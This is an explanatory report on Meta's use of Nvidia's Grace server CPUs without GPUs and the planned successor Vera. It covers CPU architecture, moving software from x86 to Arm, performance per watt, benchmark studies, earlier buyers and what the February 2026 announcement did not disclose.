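# Meta's deployment of Nvidia Grace processors without GPUs, and the plan for Vera

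## What server CPUs do and who supplied them before 2026

Grace is a central processing unit (CPU) for data centres made by Nvidia, which is far better known for its graphics processing units (GPUs). For most of Grace's life, Nvidia sold it to work alongside those GPUs. On 17 February 2026, Nvidia and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that Meta was running Grace in servers without GPUs, and that the two companies were working towards using its successor, Vera, in the same way. The deal made Meta Nvidia's first major customer for general server processors, according to XPU.pub's *Adopting Grace, Meta is Nvidia's First Major Server-Processor Customer*. Until then, companies like Meta had used Intel or AMD chips in such servers, or chips they designed themselves.

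A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system, databases, web services and program logic. This work involves many lookups and decisions, and each step often depends on the result of the previous one. A GPU does many similar calculations at once, which suits the large multiplications inside AI models. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) describes the CPU as primarily a "load-store machine", which mostly fetches and stores data, and the GPU as a vector and matrix machine that can do orders of magnitude more computation. GPUs need a CPU, called the host CPU, to send them work and data. A standalone CPU sits in a server without GPUs.

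### One request through Meta's data centres

*Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, an overview from inside the company, describes what happens when someone opens Facebook on a phone. The phone connects to a small Meta site nearby, one of hundreds around the world. If the phone requests a photo and the site has a copy, the site sends it. A news feed is different for every person and every visit, so the site forwards that request over Meta's private fibre network to one of the company's large data-centre regions, where a load balancer passes it to a web server.

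The web server runs a PHP program on a CPU. Meta keeps more than half a million servers for this job. The program calls other services, of which Meta has roughly ten thousand, to fetch the data the page needs, such as the person's friends, the friends' posts and any unread messages. A database stores the friendships in memory and on solid-state drives. These steps all run on CPUs. Some of the services then call a recommendation model to choose posts or advertisements, and that model may run on other hardware.

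Facebook's older feed ranked posts from a person's friends, who typically numbered a few hundred. Short videos changed this in the late 2010s, because Meta now had to choose for each person from everything anyone had uploaded. To do this, Meta represents each video as a list of numbers, with similar videos having similar lists, and trains a model to predict from a person's past clicks what they may want next. This takes a very large amount of arithmetic, which Meta does on GPUs and its own accelerator, MTIA. A CPU then uses the results to put the page together.

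*DCPerf* (Su, Dhanotia and colleagues, 2025) presents the set of test programs that Meta uses to decide which CPUs to buy. The programs were chosen to match the jobs that draw the most power on Meta's general-purpose servers: news-feed ranking, web pages, data caching, analytics on stored data, and video encoding. A web request takes about a billion instructions, while a cache lookup takes about a thousand, and a single server answers about a million lookups a second. A processor that does well on one job may do badly on another, so whether one chip is "faster" than another can depend on the job.

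### The parts of a CPU that decide its speed

A core is the part of a CPU that carries out instructions, and a server CPU has dozens or more. A thread is one stream of instructions. Many x86 cores can work on two threads at once, and the operating system then counts each as two logical cores, so core counts from different makers are not directly comparable. Meta's x86 servers went from 36 logical cores in the 2018 model to 176 in the 2023 model, and Su and colleagues measured 4.5 times the performance on production work with the newer model.

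Cores are much faster than main memory, so a chip keeps recently used data and instructions in a small, fast store called a cache, where the core can get them without waiting. Meta's web application runs to millions of lines of code, far more than fits in the cache nearest the core, so the core often stalls while the next instructions arrive. One CPU vendor changed its chip's rules for what to keep in cache. In the vendor's own tests on a stand-in for the web application, misses in the first-level instruction cache fell by 36%. Facebook's real web application then ran 2.9% faster, which adds up to a large gain across half a million servers.

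Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can move to and from main memory each second. Su and colleagues found that Meta's production workloads used an average of between 19 and 36 gigabytes a second, or around 30% of what the server could supply. Judging by these averages, bandwidth was not the main limit on performance.

The last term is NUMA, for non-uniform memory access, in which a core reaches some parts of memory more slowly than others. This usually happens in servers with two CPUs, each with its own memory attached. A core that needs data from the other CPU's memory has to send the request across the link between them. Briefly's *Amazon keeps pressure on Intel, AMD with 192-core Graviton5* quotes David Brown, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as saying this can take up to three times as long in certain scenarios. Meta's standard server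 for non-AI work has only one CPU, so it avoids the delay from crossing between CPUs. Nvidia also sells Grace as a module of two joined chips, which may have a similar delay.

### x86, Arm and the cost of moving between them

An instruction set defines the basic commands a processor can execute and how each is written in binary. Most server CPUs use one of two instruction sets, x86 or Arm. Intel and AMD make x86 chips. The British company Arm owns the Arm instruction set and licenses it, along with ready-made core designs, to firms that want to build chips. Grace uses the Arm instruction set and cores that Arm designed.

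A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on Arm, but anyone who has the source code can recompile it, which translates it into Arm's commands. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the long-held view that this translation is the hard part. It examines the 38,156 code changes Google made so that its software would run on Arm as well as x86. About 1% of them changed the program code itself. About 84% edited build and configuration files, mostly by a line or so, and Google's tools generated nearly all of those edits automatically.

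The trouble came after compiling. Some programs called special instructions that exist only on x86. One number format has a different precision on the two architectures, and tests that expected exactly the same decimal result failed. Memory limits that engineers had tuned for x86 turned out too tight, and programs crashed. The nastiest faults concern memory ordering. An x86 chip gives fairly strong guarantees about the order in which other cores see one core's writes, and Arm gives weaker ones. A program with a missing safeguard can therefore run for years on x86 and then fail on Arm, now and then, with no obvious cause. (Google had already caught many such bugs, because it routinely ran its tests with tools that look for them.)

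Google moves each program to Arm in stages. Engineers first fix the tests that break on Arm, then set up automatic testing and configure releases for both Arm and x86. They run the new version on some Arm machines and watch it before letting it run anywhere. A monitoring system compares the Arm copies with the x86 copies. If the Arm copies crash or return errors significantly more often, the system moves the program back to x86, files a bug and tries again 30 days later. Meanwhile, engineers tune the program for speed.

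Google had to port more than its biggest programs to Arm, because its 50 largest internal users account for only about 60% of its computing, and Arm machines that can run just a few programs will often stand idle. By the time of the paper, it had ported about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 packages, which Christopher and colleagues report was enough to use the Arm machines effectively. Much of the remaining effort went into tools that Google will not have to build again.

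Meta is fairly well placed to do the same. It keeps the code for all its projects in one repository, compiles its releases from the latest version, and releases a new build of its web functions every three hours, so recompiling is routine. It also had experience with Arm by 2025, because it was installing Nvidia GPU systems with Grace as the host CPU. Arm also described working with Meta to tune compilers, libraries and AI frameworks for Arm chips.

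However, Meta strongly prefers uniform hardware. It offers its engineers a single type of server for non-AI work, and every added type costs money to introduce and maintain. If the programs meant for a special server grow more slowly than planned, the spare machines may not suit other work. A new CPU therefore has to be enough of an improvement to justify the added cost and risk.

### Performance per watt

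The measure on which Arm chips most often compete is performance per watt:

performance per watt = (work done per second) ÷ (power drawn in watts)

A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel and the result is work done per joule of energy.

Suppose there are two hypothetical servers, A and B. Server A answers 60,000 requests a second and draws 300 watts, which is 200 requests per joule. Server B answers 45,000 requests a second and draws 180 watts, which is 250 requests per joule. B is slower, but its performance per watt is 25% higher. A hall with 900 kilowatts of power available can run 3,000 of A, which together answer 180 million requests a second, or 5,000 of B, which answer 225 million.

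*Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes power as "the most constrained resource" in a data centre, because builders fix the supply at construction and it is hard to expand during the site's life of 20 to 30 years. Servers and network equipment are easier to replace. In slides presented in August 2025, Meta (2025) likewise concluded that engineers should optimise for performance per watt rather than raw performance.

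AI has made the limit tighter and saved power more valuable. If the hall in the example needs to handle only 180 million requests a second, 4,000 of server B can do it while drawing 720 kilowatts. That leaves 180 kilowatts free, enough for one of Meta's systems with 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which draws about 140 kilowatts. Su and colleagues argue that a CPU that costs more over its life may still be the better purchase if its efficiency makes room for more AI servers. But in the example, Meta would have to buy, house and maintain 1,000 more machines than with server A, and a chip with better performance per watt can easily have worse performance per dollar.

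How one measures performance matters as much. For each of its test programs, Meta divides throughput by the average power of the whole server and compares the result with that of its 2018 x86 server. It then takes the geometric mean over all the programs. In 2023 Meta began designing a server around an Arm CPU and tested two candidates from different vendors this way. The 72-core candidate beat Meta's newest x86 server by 25% overall and by 92% on data analytics, but the two were nearly equal on the program that represents Facebook's web pages. The 160-core candidate did 57% worse than the newest x86 server and did worst on web work, which Su and colleagues attribute to its smaller instruction cache.

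Meta chose the 72-core chip, whose maker Su and colleagues do not name. Grace also has 72 cores, but the core count alone does not show that the chip was Grace.

Arm chips are not inherently more or less efficient than x86 chips, so a buyer has to test the particular chip. The choice of test can also reverse the result. The 160-core Arm chip came out ahead of the x86 server on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard industry benchmark, but lost badly to it on Meta's own programs. A vendor's figure for performance per watt is therefore of little use unless the buyer knows which workload it was measured on.

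### Who made server CPUs at the start of 2026

Intel and AMD sold their x86 server processors, Xeon and Epyc, to any buyer. Chips sold this way are called merchant processors. Almost all server software already ran on x86, so buyers did not have to port anything. Su and colleagues describe four generations of production server at Meta, introduced between 2018 and 2023, and all four used x86 processors.

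The large cloud companies had meanwhile begun to design Arm CPUs for their own data centres. Amazon was first, with Graviton in 2018. Google followed with Axion and Microsoft with Cobalt. None of the three sold these chips to other data-centre operators, but customers could rent time on them through the cloud. All three companies used core designs from Arm's Neoverse family, and Grace, Axion and the fourth generation of Graviton use the same version. By December 2025 Amazon had a fifth generation of Graviton, with 192 cores. Amazon reported in *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* (2025) that Graviton had supplied more than half of the new CPU capacity in its cloud for the third year in a row, which left little doubt that Arm CPUs worked in large data centres.

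Selling Arm server chips to other companies was harder. Ampere Computing, founded in 2017 by a former president of Intel, was the best-known firm to try, and Oracle, Microsoft and Google all offered cloud machines with its processors. SoftBank's *Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) reports that Ampere's revenue fell from $151.8 million in 2022 to $46.7 million in 2023 and $16.5 million in 2024, with an operating loss of more than $500 million each year. SoftBank, the Japanese group that also controls Arm, agreed to buy Ampere for $6.5 billion and completed the purchase on 25 November 2025, according to its *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025).

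Part of the explanation is probably that the customers best able to port their software were also big enough to design their own chips. Microsoft and Google each released their own processor within about two years of offering Ampere's. Smaller companies often depend on programs they did not write and cannot recompile, so x86 was the easy choice for them. Nvidia faced the same market when it offered Grace without a GPU.

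Unlike the other big American operators, Meta had no server CPU of its own design in service, although it had the scale for one and controlled its own software. Its chip designers had worked on MTIA, which speeds up AI models and does not replace a CPU. When Meta and Arm announced their software partnership in October 2025, Meta told a reporter that the work concerned Arm chips it was already deploying, not a custom CPU like those of Microsoft, AWS and Google, according to Briefly's *Meta and Arm partner to optimize AI software for Nvidia CPUs*. In March 2026, Meta (2026) still wrote that CPUs developed with Arm "will join" its range of chips. Meta therefore had to buy its standalone CPUs from another company in February 2026.

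## Grace from 2021 to 2025: how the chip works and why few bought it alone

Nvidia announced Grace in April 2021 and named it after the computing pioneer Grace Hopper. In May 2022, it presented two modules based on the chip at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Grace and Grace Hopper ‘Superchips’ for HPC and AI workloads* (2022). One joins a Grace to a Hopper GPU, and the other joins two Graces without a GPU. Nvidia meant the GPU-free module for a wide market that included scientific computing, data analytics, enterprise and hyperscale computing, according to Spiga's *Accelerating time-to-science with the NVIDIA Superchip platform* (2023). But before the Meta deal, the module's visible buyers were mostly scientific computing centres.

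### The parts of the chip

Grace has 72 of Arm's Neoverse V2 cores. Their base speed is 3.1 GHz, and testers report top speeds between 3.3 and 3.45 GHz. Each core runs one thread at a time, so the operating system lists 72 logical cores.

A modern core can start several instructions in the same cycle if they do not depend on each other. It sends them through ports to units that add, multiply, or load and store data. Grace's core, Neoverse V2, has 17 ports. *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs* (Laukemann, Wellein and Hager, 2024) lists 12 for the core in Intel's Sapphire Rapids and 13 for the core in AMD's Genoa, the x86 server chips that competed with Grace when it came out. Grace therefore does well on code with many small, independent instructions.

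It has less of an advantage in heavy arithmetic. Scientific programs rely on vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Grace's vectors are 128 bits long and hold two double-precision numbers (the 64-bit format that most simulations use), while Intel's hold eight. Each Grace core has four vector units to make up for this. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the peak for one chip is:

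4 units × 2 numbers × 2 operations = 16 operations per core per cycle

72 cores × 3.4 GHz × 16 = 3.9 trillion operations per second

A Sapphire Rapids core can do 32 per cycle on paper.

Grace has three levels of cache. Each core has 64 KB for instructions, 64 KB for data, and a 1 MB second-level cache. All 72 cores share a 114 MB third-level cache, according to NVIDIA's specifications (an older description gives 117 MB).

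Nvidia designed the network that connects these parts and calls it the Scalable Coherency Fabric. It is a mesh of switches that pass data between the cores and the slices of shared cache spread across the chip. "Coherency" means that when one core changes a value, the others do not go on using an old copy. The mesh can carry 3.2 terabytes a second between its two halves. The operating system treats the whole chip as a single NUMA domain, meaning one pool of memory that all the cores reach at similar speed. Laukemann and colleagues ran their Sapphire Rapids chip with four such domains.

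The memory is the most unusual part. Most servers use DDR5 memory on sticks that plug into the board. Grace uses LPDDR5X, which came from phones and laptops, with error correction for server use, and the memory chips sit on the same module as the processor. There are 32 channels, each two bytes wide, and each makes 8,532 million transfers a second:

32 × 2 bytes × 8,532 million = 546 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

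That is the theoretical limit. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith measured 449 GB/s on Grace, the baseline for their test of its successor (*NVIDIA Vera*, 2026).

According to Nvidia's technical description of the chip, it chose LPDDR5X memory because it gives up to 53% more bandwidth than eight channels of DDR5 at a similar cost, and uses an eighth of the power for each gigabyte per second. (Nvidia puts it at a fifth on its product page.) The stacked memory that GPUs use would have been faster still, but it cost more than three times as much per gigabyte and would have allowed only an eighth of the capacity. But because the LPDDR5X is on the module, buyers have to choose 120, 240 or 480 GB per chip when ordering. The 480 GB option is also slower, with a specified bandwidth of up to 384 GB/s, compared with up to 512 GB/s for the two smaller sizes.

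### How Grace feeds a GPU

Grace's memory makes more sense given its main job of supporting a GPU, whose own memory is very fast but small. In the Grace Hopper module that Harris (2023) presented for Nvidia, the GPU has 96 GB and the Grace beside it has 480 GB. NVLink-C2C connects the two chips at 900 GB/s in total, or 450 GB/s in each direction.

A program that works on 300 GB of data can keep what the GPU needs most often in the GPU's 96 GB of memory and leave the rest in Grace's memory. The GPU can read the rest directly across the link, or the software can copy a piece over before the GPU needs it, while the GPU is busy with something else. Results that the GPU has finished with move to Grace's memory to free up space.

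In most other servers this traffic goes over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. The PCIe generation that Grace uses carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so refilling the GPU's 96 GB would take 1.5 seconds. NVLink-C2C could do it in 0.21 seconds, or 0.25 seconds from the 480 GB version of Grace, whose memory supplies at most 384 GB/s. The difference matters because an expensive GPU sits idle while it waits for data.

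The link is also coherent, which means that programs on the CPU and the GPU can use both memories at the same time without first copying data from one to the other, according to NVIDIA's description of Grace Hopper. Programmers can therefore treat Grace's memory as a slower extension of the GPU's, but a program that uses the slower memory too often will run slowly.

This job probably explains much of the design. A fast link is little use if the memory behind it is slow, and the Sapphire Rapids chip that Laukemann and colleagues tested could supply at most 307 GB/s, too little to fill NVLink-C2C in even one direction. Nvidia needed wide memory and a mesh with room for the GPU's traffic. It had less need for exceptional cores, and could use Arm's. XPU.pub calls Grace "a glorified DMA controller", a phrase it admits is overly glib. A DMA controller is a simple circuit that copies data between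 a computer's parts so that the processor does not have to.

### The versions without a GPU

The Grace CPU Superchip joins two Grace chips with NVLink-C2C, in effect putting a two-processor server on one module. It has 144 cores and up to 960 GB of memory, and Nvidia rates it at 500 watts including the memory. The Grace CPU C1 is a single chip that a buyer can set to draw between 140 and 250 watts, again including memory. Nvidia offers it for cloud computing, storage and telecoms. In early 2024 nobody could yet buy a single Grace on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Grace Superchip loses to Intel Sapphire Rapids in HPC performance benchmarks*. Nvidia lists both versions in its current range, alongside Vera.

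The Superchip has two NUMA domains, one for each chip, and data passing between them have to cross the link. In *Evaluation of the NVIDIA Grace Superchip in the HPE/Cray XD Isambard 3*, Green, Gilham and colleagues sent short messages between two Superchip servers whose network cards were attached to the second chip. A message took just under 2 microseconds from a core on that chip and almost 1 microsecond longer from a core on the first chip. The researchers suspect that crossing between the chips caused the extra delay.

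For comparison with the Superchip, an x86 server of the same period that Laukemann and colleagues tested had two Intel Xeon Platinum 8470 processors. Together they had 104 cores, 614 GB/s of theoretical memory bandwidth and a rated power of 700 watts.

Bandwidth per core:

- Superchip: 1,024 GB/s ÷ 144 cores = 7.1 GB/s
- Intel server: 614 GB/s ÷ 104 cores = 5.9 GB/s

Cores per watt:

- Superchip: 144 cores ÷ 500 W = 0.29
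- Intel server: 104 cores ÷ 700 W = 0.15

The Superchip has nearly twice as many cores per watt, and the real gap is wider because Intel's 700 watts exclude memory. The Superchip's lead in bandwidth per core is only about 20%. However, a different x86 server can change either result. Among the machines in Bristol that Green and colleagues compared, a 64-core Intel server had 9.6 GB/s per core, and a 128-core AMD Bergamo chip had 0.36 cores per watt, also excluding memory. Cores also differ in how much work they do, so these figures don't measure performance per watt.

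### What independent tests found

Nearly all the independent tests of Grace come from scientific computing. Two groups published the first results in January 2024, both using engineering samples. One group, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, found that five simulation programs ran between 1.3 and 4.28 times as fast on Grace as on the centre's existing supercomputer (Banchelli, Vinyals-Ylla-Catala and colleagues, 2024, *NVIDIA Grace Superchip Early Evaluation for HPC Applications*). One of the researchers worked for Nvidia. The older machine had 48 Intel cores per server from a much earlier generation, so Grace was very likely to be faster.

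The second group, from the universities at Buffalo and Stony Brook, compared Grace with a stronger competitor, a version of Sapphire Rapids with very fast stacked memory. That makes its paper, *First Impressions of the NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip*, the more useful of the two. In the group's tests, Grace was 17% slower at multiplying matrices but 9% faster at Linpack, the test that ranks supercomputers. It was 6% to 18% slower in Gromacs, which simulates molecules, and 7% faster in OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids.

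To investigate why results differ in this way, Laukemann and colleagues ran small loops of code on Nvidia's Grace, Intel's Sapphire Rapids and AMD's Genoa and recorded what the cores did. The Intel chip had a theoretical peak of 6.32 trillion double-precision operations a second, compared with 3.92 trillion for Grace. In the tests, Grace reached 3.82 trillion, the Intel chip 3.49 trillion and the 96-core AMD chip 5.1 trillion. The Intel chip heats up under its widest vector instructions and had to slow from 3.8 GHz to 2.0 GHz when all its cores were busy, while Grace stayed at 3.4 GHz throughout.

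In non-vector arithmetic, a Grace core could complete four additions or multiplications per cycle, compared with two for an Intel or AMD core. Grace also wasted less memory bandwidth. When a program writes to a location that is not in the cache, a processor normally fetches the old contents first, even if the program is about to overwrite all of them. In a test that only wrote data, Grace automatically skipped all of these unnecessary reads. Intel's chip avoided at most a quarter of them, and AMD's avoided them only if the program used special instructions. Measured memory bandwidth was 467 GB/s for Grace, 360 GB/s for AMD's chip and 273 GB/s for Intel's.

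These were loops of a few instructions, not whole programs. In *ARM SVE Unleashed* (2025), Shi, Schieffer and colleagues measured how much real software gains from Grace's vector units without being rewritten. They tested 13 applications, including image recognition, a small language model, a quantum simulator and several standard mathematical routines. They compiled one version of each without vector instructions and others with them, then ran the programs on one core and on all 72, which made 26 cases.

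Fifteen of the 26 programs ran faster with SVE, Arm's newer set of vector instructions. Image recognition and the language model gained most, running 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast on one core. They use 32-bit numbers, four of which fit in each of Grace's short vectors. Only two double-precision numbers fit, so vectors can at most double the speed of double-precision programs. Double-precision matrix multiplication came fairly close to that limit. For another six programs, the compiler cut the number of instructions, but they ran no faster because they were waiting for memory. The compiler could not use vectors effectively in the remaining five.

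Shi and colleagues compared Grace only with itself, so their study cannot show whether an x86 chip would have been better. It shows that the Arm compilers had become good enough to use the hardware, and that memory can limit a program even on a chip with as much bandwidth as Grace. They measured only 250 GB/s on their machine, which had the 480 GB version with the slower memory.

*Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (Venieri, Madella and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most complete comparison. It covers a Grace Superchip, a 112-core server with two Sapphire Rapids processors, and the 64-core Sophgo SG2044. The Sophgo chip uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build on, and is made with an older manufacturing process. All three machines used the same compiler and open-source mathematics library. The table gives results with every core in use, except for text generation, where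 each machine used 64 cores.

| Test | What it mainly depends on | Grace Superchip | 2 × Intel Sapphire Rapids | Sophgo SG2044 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth | 662 | 409 | 107 |
| HPL, i.e. Linpack (billion operations/s) | Double-precision arithmetic | 2,818 | 5,210 | 294 |
| HPL-MxP (billion operations/s) | Mixed-precision arithmetic | 6,582 | 6,656 | 537 |
| HPCG (billion operations/s) | Irregular access to memory | 78.9 | 54.8 | 7.0 |
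| OpenFOAM (seconds, lower is better) | Memory bandwidth and delay | 33.5 | 44.6 | 284.8 |
| PLUTO, astrophysics (seconds, lower is better) | Mostly arithmetic | 23.6 | 31.8 | 296 |
| Language model, reading a prompt (tokens/s) | Arithmetic | 587 | 489 | 65 |
| Language model, writing text (tokens/s) | Memory bandwidth | 50.9 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

Grace was ahead of Intel in six of the eight tests, about level in one, and far behind in HPL. Some of these margins call for caution, and Grace's HPL result looks too low. *MareNostrum5's Graceful Landing* (Trimmel, Banchelli and Vicente, 2025) reports 5,500 billion operations a second on the same kind of module in Barcelona, nearly twice as many as in the later study. A server with two Sapphire Rapids chips reached 6,610 billion. Intel's lead was 20% in Barcelona, compared with 85% in the later study. The mathematics library or its settings probably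 account for much of the difference between the two studies.

Grace generated text more than three times as fast as the Intel server, but that lead is unlikely to hold in general. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a processor has to read a large part of the model from memory, so one would expect Grace to win. But the Sophgo chip also beat Intel, with about a quarter of Intel's memory bandwidth, so something other than bandwidth must have slowed the Intel server.

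The pattern in memory-heavy programs is more reliable because separate groups found it on separate machines. In tests by Trimmel and colleagues, Grace led by 134 to 80 in HPCG and was 1.6 times as fast as Intel in OpenFOAM. In Bristol, Green and colleagues measured almost 1,000 GB/s on a Superchip, which only the Intel chip with stacked memory could match. The 662 GB/s in the table is lower because Venieri and colleagues tested the 960 GB version, which Nvidia specifies at 768 GB/s.

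This advantage has a limit, though. In HPCG, the Superchip was as fast with 72 cores, spread over both chips, as with all 144, because half the cores already used all the memory bandwidth. On programs like this, a buyer pays for more cores than the memory can supply with data.

Green and colleagues also found that AMD's 128-core Bergamo beat the Superchip on one size of Gromacs problem and in a neutron simulation that jumps around in memory and so gains little from high bandwidth. They call Grace a "workhorse" with no significant weakness, which seems fair for scientific work in 2025. But these studies did not include the web pages, caches and databases that a company like Meta runs on its CPUs.

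### Who bought it, and who did not

The University of Bristol bought GPU-free Grace for Isambard 3, a national supercomputer for British researchers. It has 384 Superchips and 55,296 cores, and draws around 300 kilowatts. The University of Bristol's *Isambard 3 receives £10 million investment creating one of world's TOP500 supercomputers* called it one of the first systems based on Grace. It went into service in January 2025. By then, its Linpack speed of about 2 million billion operations a second put it just outside the list of the 500 fastest machines, according to University of Bristol (2025). Green and colleagues say the university chose Grace for its energy efficiency and memory bandwidth.

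The Barcelona Supercomputing Center installed 408 Superchips as one section of its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, next to a larger system of Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Together the two centres had fewer than 1,600 Grace chips without GPUs, compared with Meta's half a million web servers.

Many more centres wanted Grace with a GPU than without one. AIwire's *Grace Hopper Gets Busy with Science* (2024) lists Alps in Switzerland, JUPITER in Germany, Helios in Poland, DeltaAI in Illinois and Miyabi in Japan, among others. Venieri and colleagues report that by June 2026 Grace was in 25 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, more than any other Arm processor, but that figure includes the machines with GPUs.

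Scientific centres were natural customers for the Superchip. Their simulations often stream large amounts of data through the processor, which is where Grace is strongest. The centres' servers typically have 256 or 512 GB of memory, as The Next Platform's *Nvidia’s “Grace” Arm CPU Holds Its Own Against X86 For HPC* points out, so Grace's fixed memory sizes were acceptable. Researchers also usually have their programs' source code and can recompile it for Grace.

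Even so, moving software to Grace took some work. The early testers in Barcelona had to rename variables in one program to get around a fault in Nvidia's compiler, and an ocean model crashed when they built it with Arm's compiler. In early 2025, Green and colleagues still had trouble with three of the four compilers they tried and used only GCC, the standard free one, for their comparison. They warn that some applications are available only for x86 and would need porting.

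The case for buying Grace was much weaker for the large cloud companies, which were already designing their own Arm processors. They would have paid Nvidia's profit margin for cores they could license from Arm themselves. Grace also offered a fast link to Nvidia's GPUs, which a server without GPUs does not need, and very high memory bandwidth, which ordinary data-centre work like Meta's rarely needs.

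The fixed memory was probably another obstacle. Cloud companies rent out machines with many different memory sizes, and with DDR5 they can fit more sticks to the same processor. The Intel server that Venieri and colleagues tested had 2 terabytes, about twice what a Superchip can hold. Many of the cloud companies' customers also still depended on x86 software.

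## The announcement of February 2026: what Meta agreed to and what was left unsaid

Meta already had many Grace chips in its data centres before it announced a deployment without GPUs. They came in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which each combine 36 Grace chips with 72 of the then-current Blackwell GPUs. Because Grace is an Arm processor, some of Meta's software had to run well on Arm even if the company never bought a standalone Arm server. In October 2025, Meta and Arm announced a partnership to work on this.

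### The partnership with Arm in October 2025

The announcement came on 15 October. SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *Meta to use Arm’s energy-efficient Neoverse GPUs for some AI workloads* (2025), a headline that is wrong because Arm's Neoverse cores are CPU cores. Most of the partnership concerned software. Arm said the companies had together tuned PyTorch, an open-source framework for building and running AI models, and FBGEMM, a library for multiplying matrices.

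A library like FBGEMM gets its speed from short loops that engineers write for one type of chip. On Intel and AMD processors, these loops use AVX2 and AVX-512 vector instructions, which Arm chips do not have. Briefly describes the job as moving such code to Arm's own vector instructions. Once engineers have done this, every program that calls the library can run faster on Arm without being changed. Grace has the same cores with or without a GPU beside it, so this work would also help on standalone servers.

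Arm also expected Meta's ranking and recommendation systems to run faster and use less power on Neoverse-based machines than on x86. It said Neoverse would let Meta reach "performance-per-watt parity" across its infrastructure, but did not say with what. If Arm meant parity with x86, this claim was much more modest than the first. It would also fit Meta's own tests, in which a 72-core Arm chip was well ahead of x86 on data analytics but about equal on web pages. Arm gave no figures for either claim.

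Neither company mentioned servers without GPUs in October, and the only Arm chips at Meta that Briefly identifies are those in Nvidia's racks.

### The wording of the February release

On 17 February 2026, Nvidia and Meta each published an announcement of their new partnership, and nearly all the detail about CPUs was in Nvidia's. Meta (2026) did not mention Grace or standalone CPUs, and used the word "CPUs" only once, in a quotation from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke only of building clusters with Vera Rubin, the platform that combines Vera with Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. Meta referred readers to Nvidia's newsroom for more information.

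The public description of the Grace deployment comes mostly from Nvidia, which sells the chips, so the exact wording matters. That does not make the deployment small or doubtful, since Nvidia had a new line of business to promote and Meta had little reason to advertise which CPUs it bought.

Nvidia wrote that the two companies were "continuing" to deploy Grace for Meta's production applications, meaning its live services, so Meta was already using Grace before this deal. It is less clear when Meta first used it without GPUs, because "continuing" could also cover the Grace chips in the NVL72 racks. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) described the standalone servers as planned, and as a first for Meta. However, Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production* reports that Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president of hyperscale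 and high-performance computing, said Meta was seeing up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads. Meta had therefore at least tested Grace on its own programs. Most likely it had some standalone Grace servers in use by February and intended to add many more.

Nvidia also called this the first large-scale "Grace-only" deployment. The term describes the servers and does not mean that Meta had stopped using other CPUs. Centres in Bristol and Barcelona had run Grace without GPUs before Meta did, with a few hundred Superchips each. Nvidia presumably had a much larger number in mind for Meta, but it did not define "large-scale".

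According to Electronic Design's *NVIDIA to Supply Millions of GPUs and CPUs to Meta*, the deployment would come with investment in CPU software libraries to improve performance per watt with each generation. This sounds like the work Meta and Arm had announced in October, now with Nvidia taking part.

The wording on Vera was the most cautious. The companies were working together on deploying it, with "the potential for large-scale deployment in 2027". That wording would be true even if Meta had not yet ordered any Vera chips. Meta had tried Vera on some of its workloads, and Buck called the results very promising, but those results did not oblige Meta to buy.

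The rest of the deal covered millions of Blackwell GPUs and their successors (Rubin), along with Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches, which connect servers. Meta also adopted Nvidia's confidential computing for AI features in WhatsApp, to protect data while a processor is working on it.

The February release combined new commitments with projects already under way. NVIDIA had announced in 2025 that Meta was standardising on Spectrum-X. It is hard to tell from the release how much of the CPU deployment was new.

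### What the companies did not disclose

The two announcements left out most of what a reader would need to judge the size of the CPU deal:

- Neither company gave the number of Grace chips or servers. They also did not specify whether Meta was buying the single-chip C1 or the two-chip Superchip, or with how much memory.
- They did not disclose a price, for the CPUs or for the deal as a whole.
- They did not name the sites. Nvidia said that Meta would use systems both in its own data centres and through Nvidia's cloud partners, which are companies that rent out Nvidia hardware. But it did not give the split, as TechInformed's *Meta commits to millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs* points out. Other companies may therefore own some of the machines that Meta uses.
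- They did not publish a delivery schedule or any minimum quantity that Meta had to buy.
- They did not identify the applications that would run on Grace, or explain whether the new servers would replace x86 machines or add to them.

The last of these omissions is easy to miss. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Meta Expand AI Platform Alliance* concluded that Grace and Vera were displacing x86 at Meta. That may be true in the sense that Meta could have bought x86 servers for the same work. But Meta was expanding very quickly and could install many Grace servers without removing any Intel or AMD ones.

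Ben Bajarin, an analyst at the consultancy Creative Strategies, thought the whole deal was worth billions of dollars, while The Register expected tens of billions, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*. Bloomberg put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 9%. Nvidia's data-centre business alone brought in $194 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, so Meta was probably already paying Nvidia more than $17 billion a year. At that rate, it would spend tens of billions within a few years even if the February deal had added nothing. The estimates are plausible, but they do not show how much new business Nvidia won, let alone how much of it was for CPUs.

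HotHardware also repeated an unconfirmed estimate that the deal was worth more than $100 billion. The reasoning was that Meta's capital spending would rise from $72 billion in 2025 to as much as $135 billion in 2026, and that most of the increase would go to Nvidia. But Meta's range for 2026 is $115 billion to $135 billion, so the increase is at most $63 billion, and Meta also has to pay for buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' chips. A deal lasting several years could still exceed $100 billion, but Meta's budget for one year does not show that this one does.

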